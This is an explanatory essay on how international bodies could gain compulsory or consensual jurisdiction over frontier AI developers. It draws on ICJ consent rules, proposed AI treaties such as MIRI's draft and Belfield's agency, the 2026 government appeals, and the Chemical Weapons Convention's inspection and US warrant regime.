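# Compulsory and Consensual Jurisdiction over AI Developers in International Oversight

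## What jurisdiction over a company means and whose consent counts

Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make rules for someone, decide a case about them, or enforce the decision. A state has all three kinds of authority over the companies on its territory and does not need their consent. International institutions start with less authority because theirs comes from treaties between states, and a treaty normally creates duties only for the states that joined it.

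Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fits badly into this arrangement because private companies build most of it. An international oversight body for frontier AI would set rules, check compliance or decide disputes, and would have to deal with both developers and host states. A developer is a company or other organisation that trains frontier models. Its host state is the state whose law governs it because it is registered, has its headquarters or has its computing there, and a developer can have more than one. Developers and host states may each accept or refuse the body's involvement, so anyone who designs such a body has to decide which of these refusals can stop it.

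### Making rules, deciding cases and enforcing decisions

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds, and an institution can hold one without the others. A parliament that requires a licence for large training runs uses prescriptive jurisdiction, the authority to make rules. A court that hears a case against a developer for training without a licence uses adjudicative jurisdiction, the authority to decide cases. The officers who then cut the power to the data centre, or take the fine out of the developer's bank account, use enforcement jurisdiction.

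A state can normally both make rules for companies within its territory and enforce them there. In some circumstances it may also make rules about what a foreign company does abroad, but it may not send officers into another state's territory to enforce them without that state's consent. An international institution faces the same limit and usually has no police of its own.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, is the standard example. Its judgments are binding and final. If the losing state ignores one, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, as Switzerland and six other governments explain in the Swiss foreign ministry's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014). They add that states usually make every effort to comply. One exception is Russia, which has a veto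 in the Security Council and was still attacking Ukraine in violation of an ICJ order when the Court celebrated its eightieth anniversary in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026).

An oversight body might hold any of five powers over a developer:

- to demand information, such as the results of safety tests or the size of a planned training run
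- to inspect, which means sending people into offices and data centres or giving them access to the models themselves
- to order a halt to a training run or a release
- to fine
- to judge disputes, including a developer's complaint that the body itself has overstepped.

These powers differ in how much enforcement they need. A fine or a demand for information needs none unless the developer refuses, and a developer with a reputation to protect may well comply. Inspectors need access from the first day, and the host state can keep them out of the country. A halt order is probably the hardest to enforce, because a developer that ignores it for long enough can finish the training run, and a later fine does not undo that.

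### Consent at the International Court of Justice

*The Shift from the Consensual to the Compulsory Paradigm in International Adjudication* (Romano, 2007) traces the modern rule on consent to a 1923 advisory case. The League of Nations had asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, about a dispute between Finland and Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia, which was not then a member of the League, refused to take part. The judges declined to answer, holding that a state does not have to submit its disputes to a court or an arbitrator unless it consents. In domestic courts, by contrast, a plaintiff can sue without the defendant's consent.

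A company cannot be a party before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because Article 34 of the Court's Statute opens cases only to states. The Court can hear a company's grievance only if a state takes it up as its own. Nor can the Court reach private persons directly, even as witnesses. Under Article 44, it must apply to the government of the territory concerned to serve a notice on anyone other than the parties' representatives or to gather evidence on the spot.

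UN membership gives states access to the Court, but the Court also needs jurisdiction, which Article 36 allows it to obtain in several ways. Two states already in dispute can sign a special agreement that sends the case to the Court. A treaty, such as one on consular relations, can contain a clause that sends future disputes about the treaty there. A state can also file a declaration under the optional clause, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has done the same. Donoghue (2021), the Court's president at the time, put special agreements at about 15% of the Court's contentious cases, optional-clause declarations at about 30% and treaties at about 40% in *Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. A state can also accept jurisdiction after the other side has filed, either expressly or by appearing and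 pleading.

The optional clause is a compromise from 1920. The League had asked ten jurists for a draft, and they wanted compulsory jurisdiction over every member. Britain, France and Japan opposed this. Belgium, Portugal and the South American states supported it because it would let them take a stronger state to court without that state's consent. The states agreed that each could opt in, with as many reservations as it liked. Take-up has never been close to universal. Romano counts 32 of the 52 signatories in the time of the older court, and 66 of 191 UN members when he wrote. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) gives 75 of 193 members after Iceland's declaration of February 2026. The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers. The United Nations' list of declarations records the United States' declaration as ended and has no entry for China.

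Jurisdiction under the optional clause is compulsory once a case begins, but it depends on a declaration that the state earlier chose to file. A state that has filed one can become the defendant in a case it never foresaw, and it cannot end the case just by objecting. If it disputes the Court's jurisdiction, the Court decides the point (Article 36). If it stays away, Article 53 lets the Court proceed without it, provided that the judges satisfy themselves on jurisdiction and on the merits. In the 1980s, the United States delegation walked out of a case that Nicaragua had brought, and the Court ruled against the United States anyway.

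Advance consent also limits what a court may decide. Donoghue recounts that Bosnia could sue Serbia over the war of 1992–95 only through the Genocide Convention, so the judges could decide whether the atrocities amounted to genocide but could not rule on other crimes. Romano and Donoghue disagree about how strictly the Court respects such limits. Romano writes that it rarely finds that it lacks jurisdiction and leans towards the applicant in doubtful cases. Donoghue, who had sat on the Court for eleven years, writes that it takes great care, and gives examples of claims it turned away. Romano's own footnotes give her some support. Among 38 cases that one state filed alone since 1990, he lists six that the Court dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, and then adds the ten that Yugoslavia brought against NATO countries.

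### How consent moved into the past

Romano describes the ICJ as now an exception among international courts. Most of these courts used to need express and specific consent, and both sides usually cooperated in bringing the case. He argues that since about 1990 a different model has taken over, in which a state consents once, by joining an organisation, and any later case can start without further consent.

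Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state could block a ruling against it. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in the mid-1990s, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The European Court of Human Rights also moved from consensual to compulsory jurisdiction. For its first 35 years, it could hear cases only against states that had filed a declaration accepting it. In 1994, states adopted a reform that abolished the declaration, and a state must now accept the court to belong to the Council of Europe.

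Romano counted about two dozen active international courts and tribunals that could give binding decisions, and found that most of them had compulsory jurisdiction. His exceptions are the ICJ, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and, in part, the dispute system of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, all designed before 1990. He sees consent weakening even there, and calls what remains of consent "a pale simulacrum of its old self". In 1999 Peru tried to withdraw its acceptance of the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction while two cases against it were pending. The judges refused to recognise the withdrawal and told Peru that it could end the court's jurisdiction only by leaving the whole human rights convention. The same court had ruled on preliminary objections thirty times, but had upheld an objection to jurisdiction and dismissed the case only twice.

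That goes a little far. The Peruvian ruling made leaving harder but still possible, and Romano treats withdrawal as a legitimate remedy, though one with serious consequences. Governments have since used it or threatened to. In September 2026 the president of Naoero, the Pacific state called Nauru until that July, told the UN General Assembly that his country would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), as News' *Naoero president tells UN General Assembly country will withdraw from ICC* (2026) reported. A powerful state can also attack a court it never joined. The United States sanctioned the ICC in October 2026 and cut it off from American banks and technology companies, according to CityNews' *Canada backs International Criminal Court after U.S. imposes sanctions* (2026). The WTO's appeal body, which Romano cites as a sign of trade law's progress, lost its quorum in December 2019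 after the United States blocked new appointments. Romano's count describes the law in 2007, and the trend has not run in one direction since.

Compulsory jurisdiction is also of limited use if nobody can enforce the judgment. Born (2012), in *A New Generation of International Adjudication*, argues that some international tribunals can issue enforceable decisions, contrary to the common view. He thinks scholars have focused too much on the ICJ and too little on a second generation of tribunals: investment and commercial arbitration involving states, WTO panels, and claims bodies such as the one Iran and the United States set up. Winners can often enforce these tribunals' decisions by seizing a state's commercial assets, much as they would with a domestic judgment. Born also calls the tribunals' jurisdiction effectively compulsory, because a state can hardly avoid it if it wants to participate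 properly in international trade and investment. He finds that over the previous 25 years, states had concluded fewer than one treaty a year accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, compared with nearly fifty a year providing for enforceable adjudication. The newer tribunals' annual caseload was about a hundred times larger.

Two things limit what an AI oversight body could borrow from this. In investment arbitration, the company normally brings the claim against the state, whereas a regulator would be acting against a developer. The international tribunal also relies on national courts to seize assets. Born's explanation of why states accept these tribunals may be more useful. They would otherwise be excluded from something they want, and a developer might face similar pressure if access to a large market or to advanced chips depended on accepting an oversight body's decisions.

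### Two consents: the host state's and the company's

When an international court judges a state, only that state's consent is in question, and the argument is about how long ago the state gave it. With a developer, the host state and the company may each have consented or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The company has consented | The company has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| **The host state has consented** | A mining company signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a state vouches for it. | Inspectors enter a nuclear company's plant under the Euratom treaty, which European states joined and companies did not. |
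| **The host state has not consented** | A developer lets an outside institute test its model before release, without its government taking part. | The UN Security Council orders all members to freeze a named company's assets. |

The oversight body's legal position is strongest when both the state and the company have agreed. Consent may also bind a company more than it seems to, since a contractor that has agreed to inspections cannot normally refuse a particular one. Much like a state that makes an optional-clause declaration, it has agreed in advance to things it may later dislike.

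In the Euratom case, the company's refusal has no legal effect. This is compulsory jurisdiction over a company in the full sense, meaning that a body can act without the company's agreement to the particular action, whatever its state agreed to beforehand. The same arrangement is consensual for the states, so "compulsory" means little unless one specifies whom it applies to.

An oversight body that relies on a company's consent alone can get it quickly but can also lose it easily. The body has only the powers the agreement grants, and only for as long as the agreement lasts. A host state that objects to the arrangement could also end it, for instance by forbidding the developer to share its models with foreigners.

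The Security Council can freeze a company's assets without the company or its host state agreeing to that particular measure, but a host state that belongs to the United Nations accepted the Council's authority when it joined. Romano makes this point about the criminal tribunals that the Council created for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Council did not need the consent of the states concerned, and Rwanda, which had a seat on the Council at the time, voted against its own tribunal. Yet the Council's power to create the tribunals came from the UN Charter, which member states had accepted. It is hard to find a way to exercise jurisdiction over a company that does not depend on some state's consent at some stage.

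The two consents also differ in legal standing. Romano notes that the principle of consent applies to states and international organisations but not to corporations. A state can therefore invoke a rule of international law against an institution that tries to judge it without its consent, but a company cannot. The company has to rely on domestic law, its host state's willingness to defend it, or the absence of a treaty giving anyone authority over it. Asking for a company's agreement is thus often legally optional, and an institution's designers may do so because agreement comes faster than a treaty or because the company has information the institution needs. Arbitration is an exception, since an arbitrator's authority usually comes from the parties' agreement.

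### Whether international law can bind companies directly

When a treaty obliges a state to control its companies, the state usually passes an implementing law, a domestic statute that imposes corresponding duties on the companies. The companies' legal duties then come from the statute, not the treaty. A more direct approach would be a treaty that imposed duties on developers themselves, but lawyers disagree about how far international law allows this.

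On the traditional view, states are the subjects of international law, and states regulate companies. Human rights treaties follow this pattern, as do the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which restate the duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies but give companies only a non-binding "responsibility to respect" human rights. Defenders of this view do not see the absence of company duties as a gap, because companies have no formal part in making international law and a state that wants to bind them can pass its own legislation.

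Critics answer that companies have long been more than objects of regulation. Corporations now frequently have standing before international courts, as Romano observes, and the investment tribunals that Born describes hear their claims against states. If a treaty can give a company a right that it enforces in its own name, critics of corporate duties need some further argument to show why a treaty could not also give it a duty. The Supreme Court of Canada took a small step in this direction in *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers had sued a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour under customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from state practice. The majority let the claim proceed because it was not plain that customary law excludes companies. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the company had broken an international duty.

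Traditionalists can reply that states grant standing treaty by treaty, and that having standing implies nothing about duties in general. That seems right, but in saying so they also concede most of what an AI treaty would need, which is that states can write companies into a treaty when they choose to. The harder disagreement is over duties under customary law, which no treaty spells out. For a developer, the consequences of a breach are more pressing. A treaty could place its duties on developers by name and still depend on a host state's courts and officers to stop a training run.

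## What proposed international AI bodies would require of developers

Several groups have drafted plans for an international body to oversee frontier AI. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has fifteen articles and would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). MIRI offers the text as an illustration and admits to not being well versed in international law.

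Three other plans are less drastic. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and add a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require strict oversight above a certain amount of computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and would back it with an agreement on who may import advanced chips. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote a framework convention for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

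All four plans start with agreements between states. They differ in what happens if a developer objects after its host state has joined.

### Which companies the rules would reach

MIRI's draft follows the traditional pattern, in which a state promises to control its companies. Under Article IV, each party agrees to ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used to train a model, and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed that limit. Parties must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before they start, and smaller runs need no approval. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the proposed limit. Frontier developers in member states would therefore have to stop training new frontier models unless two thirds of the agency's Executive Council voted for an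 exception, such as one for medical technology.

The draft also bans some research, and for this ban it specifies how it would be enforced against developers. Article IX would require each party to give a domestic agency the power to punish researchers and organisations that break the ban, passing any statutes needed to do so. The developer's duties and penalties would come from its own state's implementing law.

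Under Belfield's plan, the international agency would oversee developers indirectly, through national governments. Governments would require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. Later they might also require companies to get official approval before starting a run. The agency would check the national regimes, much as in jurisdictional certification, where an international body certifies states and leaves governments to regulate companies. A state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

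The compute threshold largely decides how many companies a body has to deal with. Belfield expects international governance to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found in other international proposals are mostly much lower than those in domestic law. They range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, a model from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the lowest threshold would cover small companies and probably universities. An oversight body could hardly negotiate a separate contract with each of them, so a low threshold pushes drafters towards duties imposed by law, even if they would prefer to rely on consent.

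The CIGI convention defines its thresholds by risk. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, models above a "tolerable" level of risk could be developed only in an international joint laboratory. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop them until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Miotti and Wasil would instead set a threshold by computing power and reserve models above it for a multinational body. Under either proposal, private developers could not build models above these thresholds themselves, so they would have no inspections of such work to accept or refuse.

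### Who could inspect

MIRI's agency would have the widest powers of inspection. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to move any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Under Article VII, "Parties accept continuous on‑site verification of total chip usage" at these facilities, so the state consents on behalf of the chips' owners. The agency could send inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure the power supply and rerun a company's declared computations to check the declaration.

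For training runs that need reporting, the agency would also receive all the training code and supervised access to the data. It could place its own auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations, and interview their researchers. The draft asks for the owner's agreement in one case: other states may access a model they did not train only "when granted access by the model owner". This protects a developer from foreign governments but not from the agency, which can demand copies of a model at any stage of a declared run.

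A separate procedure covers suspected secret sites. A majority of the 15-member Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection, and the state where the site lies must then grant access within 24 hours. The company has no say in this, but its state and the party that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. A government that wanted to shield a developer could probably delay the inspection by withholding approval, although agreed lists of inspectors might limit the problem.

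In Belfield's plan, a developer would first deal with its own country's regulators and auditors, who might begin with anonymised reports of how a data centre uses its chips. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. The international agency would start by running evaluations, and only later monitor compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres. This slower start makes it easier for states to join, but for the first years the agency would depend on what national regulators chose to tell it.

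The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits of a developer's models, information security and governance. How much a developer could gain by refusing to cooperate with such audits depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement on this point. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". A developer that refused to admit testers would deprive policymakers of evidence under Righetti's approach, but would not get permission to continue if it had to prove safety itself.

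Miotti and Wasil's rule makes it easier to compel developers, but it may set a standard that none of them can meet. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so even a developer that cooperates fully might fail.

### Who could order a halt

Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, the agency "can issue an order to pause a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause would last until the agency considered the run safe. The article does not specify whether the order goes to the developer or to its host state. Since the surrounding duties all fall on states, the state would probably receive the order and have to make the company obey. The agency would then have compulsory jurisdiction over the developer, exercised through the state.

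The agency would have practical means to enforce the order, because its inspectors would already be watching the chips. It could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. If it could no longer verify what the hardware was doing, the hardware would have to be powered off. These controls may matter more than the order's wording, since they shorten the time in which a developer could disobey unnoticed.

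Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of AI safety institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and the EU, among others, have such institutes or similar bodies. The wording could describe two arrangements. Under the first, each institute could pause developers in its own country under national law, while the network coordinated standards. Under the second, the network would decide together and could bind a developer even when its own country's institute disagreed. Host states could adopt the first with ordinary legislation. The second would require them to give up control over their most valuable companies, so they would presumably resist it much more.

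Belfield leaves halt orders to national regulators. His proposed international agency would pressure states by cutting off their supply of chips, and governments could pressure companies the same way. A developer that rejected oversight "would not be allowed the privilege" of gathering enough chips for a frontier training run. It would formally keep a choice, but refusing would mean giving up frontier development. Born describes similar pressure on states to accept international tribunals.

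Belfield builds the chip agreement on existing export controls, and it is hard to see who would withhold chips from the United States, which leads those controls. The threat of losing chips would work much better against a smaller state that wanted to host a developer with few rules. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced that dependence.

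### Disputes and refusals

Under MIRI's draft, a developer would have little recourse against a pause order it thought was mistaken. The draft creates no court, and Article XI deals with disputes between parties, which are states. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, waits up to five days for an explanation and can then take the matter to the Executive Council. The Council can require more monitoring, make the suspected state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the Executive Council, but no veto.

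States may also appeal to the Director-General or the Executive Council when the agency takes too long over a training run, but companies may not. Researchers and organisations can ask the agency's research division to clarify or change the line between permitted and banned research, but the division does not have to agree. A developer's employees can report violations directly to the agency, anonymously if they wish, and any clause in their contracts that forbids this is void. Parties must also offer them asylum.

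This seems a serious omission. A pause could rest on tests that cannot yet establish whether a model is safe, so some orders will probably be wrong, and a pause could last indefinitely. A developer would have to persuade its government to take up the case, as companies must at the International Court of Justice. OpenAI might be able to persuade Washington, but a government that wanted good relations with the agency might refuse to act for its developer.

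If the draft treaty's terms worked as written, a developer could not escape them by moving to a state outside the treaty. Article XII lets parties take Protective Actions against any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non‑Party", on credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions range from cyber operations against the project to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The agency would not carry out Protective Actions, but its Executive Council would review each one for necessity and proportionality.

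Since the treaty would not bind non-members, MIRI bases this part on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers armed attacks, and a training run in a commercial data centre is very different from an armed attack. MIRI argues that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange and that waiting for an attack would mean acting too late. Anyone who accepts that premise has a strong reason to want such a power. Still, it would let states use force against a developer's project without anyone first hearing the developer's case.

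### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

Governments' own requests were much more modest. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint appeal, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

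The institution would thus call states together when a model became too capable, but the appeal gives it no power to stop the developer. Some press coverage made the appeal sound tougher than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that leaders had urged binding safety measures, but the word "binding" does not appear in the appeal's text. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* more accurately described the appeal as a non-binding statement that sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The appeal addresses its request for mandatory testing to the companies themselves and does not explain who would make the testing mandatory.

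The appeal's first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), although Britain's prime minister said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That article summarises a proposal by LaForge and Orr under which countries without the largest developers could make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests before release and on independent audits. A developer would then face pressure to accept oversight even if its host state stayed out.

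Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that the real issue was governments' loss of control over the companies, not control of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already act. He wanted them to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty but a weaker argument against having one, because it only works if the governments that host the developers or provide their markets are willing to act.

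China first proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that WAICO is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The announced aims do not include inspecting developers or giving them orders.

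WAICO has one advantage over the institution in the September appeal, since one of its members, China, hosts leading developers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) counts more than 6,200 AI companies in China. If WAICO's members wanted it to supervise companies, China's consent would cover many of the relevant ones. Kazakhstan has joined WAICO and signed the September appeal, so at least one government sees no conflict between the two.

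At their summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed on a narrower measure, a channel for AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue for November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. The channel would connect the two governments, and each would first have to learn of an incident from its own developers.

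Both governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders, including those of Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign, so these three American companies made their commitments without their home government. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign either.

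The developers promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They are to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training, but each developer decides when to use these mechanisms. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The declaration shows that large developers will sign an international text that their own government has not signed. It is weak evidence that they would accept orders from an outside body, because it contains no such orders.

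### Where each proposal places consent

Of the seven plans and texts, only MIRI's draft clearly gives an international body powers of its own inside a company, although the host state must still open suspected sites and punish violations. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, WAICO and the September appeal leave open whether an international body could act on a developer directly. Belfield's agency would deal mainly with states, the CIGI convention would move the riskiest work into a joint laboratory, and the Paris Declaration creates no body.

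| Who has consented | Proposals | Position of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Host state and company** | The Paris Declaration, for a developer such as Mistral AI, whose host state France also signed | It keeps its own promises under national oversight. |
| **Host state only** | MIRI's draft, in member states; the Conditional AI Safety Treaty; Belfield's agency and chip agreement; the CIGI convention | It must comply even if it objects, usually because its state makes it. |
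| **Company only** | The Paris Declaration, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft | It has made promises that its host state has not joined. |
| **Neither** | Protective Actions under MIRI's draft, against a developer in a non-member state | Other states may sabotage or destroy its hardware. |
| **Not yet settled** | WAICO; the institution in the September appeal | States would take part, but nobody has defined any duties for developers. |

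## Reaching developers through the laws of their own states

Most plans for overseeing frontier AI would bind host states and rely on them to control their developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states including the United States and China, has regulated private companies this way since 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, inks and pesticides, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to visit ordinary factories to check compliance with the ban.

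### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. Each member must also name a national authority to deal with the OPCW. States have some freedom in how they meet these obligations. India's statute gives direct legal effect to the treaty articles printed in the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, while the United States wrote its own detailed procedures.

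Under Article VI, companies then declare to their national authority what they make, process, import and export, and the state passes the information to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end, and forecasts for most listed chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year starts.

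How often inspectors visit depends on the chemical. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists substances such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 those it makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A fourth group contains plants that make other organic chemicals and could be converted to weapons production. For Schedule 3 and the fourth group, the OPCW selects sites at random without asking the owners, giving some weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about each site.

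The OPCW then notifies the state, usually two to five days ahead, and the state has to get the inspectors into the factory. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative. The inspectors mainly check whether the plant matches its declaration. They write a factual report within ten days and give it to the state, which can add comments. If something remains unexplained, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state about it and can take the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The OPCW cannot fine the company. Its members can suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty or refer a serious case to the United Nations, but any punishment of the company comes from the courts of its own state.

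The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, when 5,072 plants in 80 states were open to inspection (OPCW 2025). It had carried out 241 a year until 2019, and the number fell to about 80 during the pandemic. In 2024 inspectors visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities and 137 of the 4,441 plants in the fourth group. At that rate, a plant in the fourth group would be inspected about once every 32 years.

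None of the 200 inspections ended with what the OPCW calls an uncertainty, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three of the plants should not have been on the list. The declarations also showed discrepancies for 567 of the 807 transfers of chemicals between member states that were large enough to declare.

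The inspectors have a good record of getting into private factories in many countries. This is weaker evidence that the system would catch a company that was hiding something, because inspectors mostly start from what companies choose to declare and took samples at only six sites. An AI oversight body that covered only the largest developers would have far fewer places to visit and could inspect them all every year. But annual inspections would suit AI developers less well than chemical plants, which change little from month to month, because a training run can start and finish between two visits.

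### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including sites that nobody has declared. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within twelve hours to stop it. MIRI's draft AI treaty has the opposite default. The inspected state may not refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random.

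By the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. In the Convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. The OPCW did complete a trial run in the United States in 2001.

The threat of a challenge inspection may itself deter cheating, but this is hard to test. Governments have reasons for not using the power. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and invites a challenge in return. These reasons would also apply to AI. An oversight body whose strongest power depends on one government publicly accusing another may never get to use it, so designers who want it used would do better to let the body's own staff start an inspection.

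### Where the chain can break in the United States

Under the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, federal officials must first ask a site's owner or operator for permission to inspect it, and that person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if the government swears that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW selected it properly, and that several limits have been respected. One limit is that Schedule 3 plants and plants in the fourth group may not receive more than 20 routine inspections a year nationwide.

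A challenge inspection is harder to arrange. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning enough evidence to make a violation of the act seem likely. A foreign government's suspicion may be enough to start a challenge inspection under the Convention but too weak to convince an American judge, and that government may not want to share its intelligence. The Convention requires an inspected state to allow the greatest possible access, but lets it take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

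These warrants exist because of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects. Inspectors can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they chose the workplace under a neutral plan. Random selection by the OPCW fits this rule well. Officials can sometimes search the premises of closely regulated industries without a warrant.

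Before the United States ratified the Convention in 1997, lawyers disagreed about whether the exception would cover chemical companies. Some thought that such a heavily regulated industry could hardly expect to keep inspectors out. Others objected that international inspectors acting on a foreign government's accusation were very different from a local safety official. They could also point to *Reid v. Covert* (1957), in which the Supreme Court held that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Because Congress required warrants, the courts largely did not have to decide the question.

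AI developers would have the stronger case for requiring a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court listed only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has nothing like their history of regulation. Congress might try to make developers accept inspections without warrants in return for government contracts, but it ruled this out for chemical companies. The section headed "No abridgement of constitutional rights" in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* forbids the government to require a waiver of those rights in return for a contract or other benefit. An AI statute could omit that ban, though courts might still object to the condition.

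A larger gap in the act is that the president may deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention gives no state this right, so a refusal could be legal under U.S. law and still break the treaty. Other states could reasonably claim the same exception. For frontier AI, it might cover almost every important inspection, since a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons is both the reason to inspect it and a reason for its government to keep foreign inspectors out.

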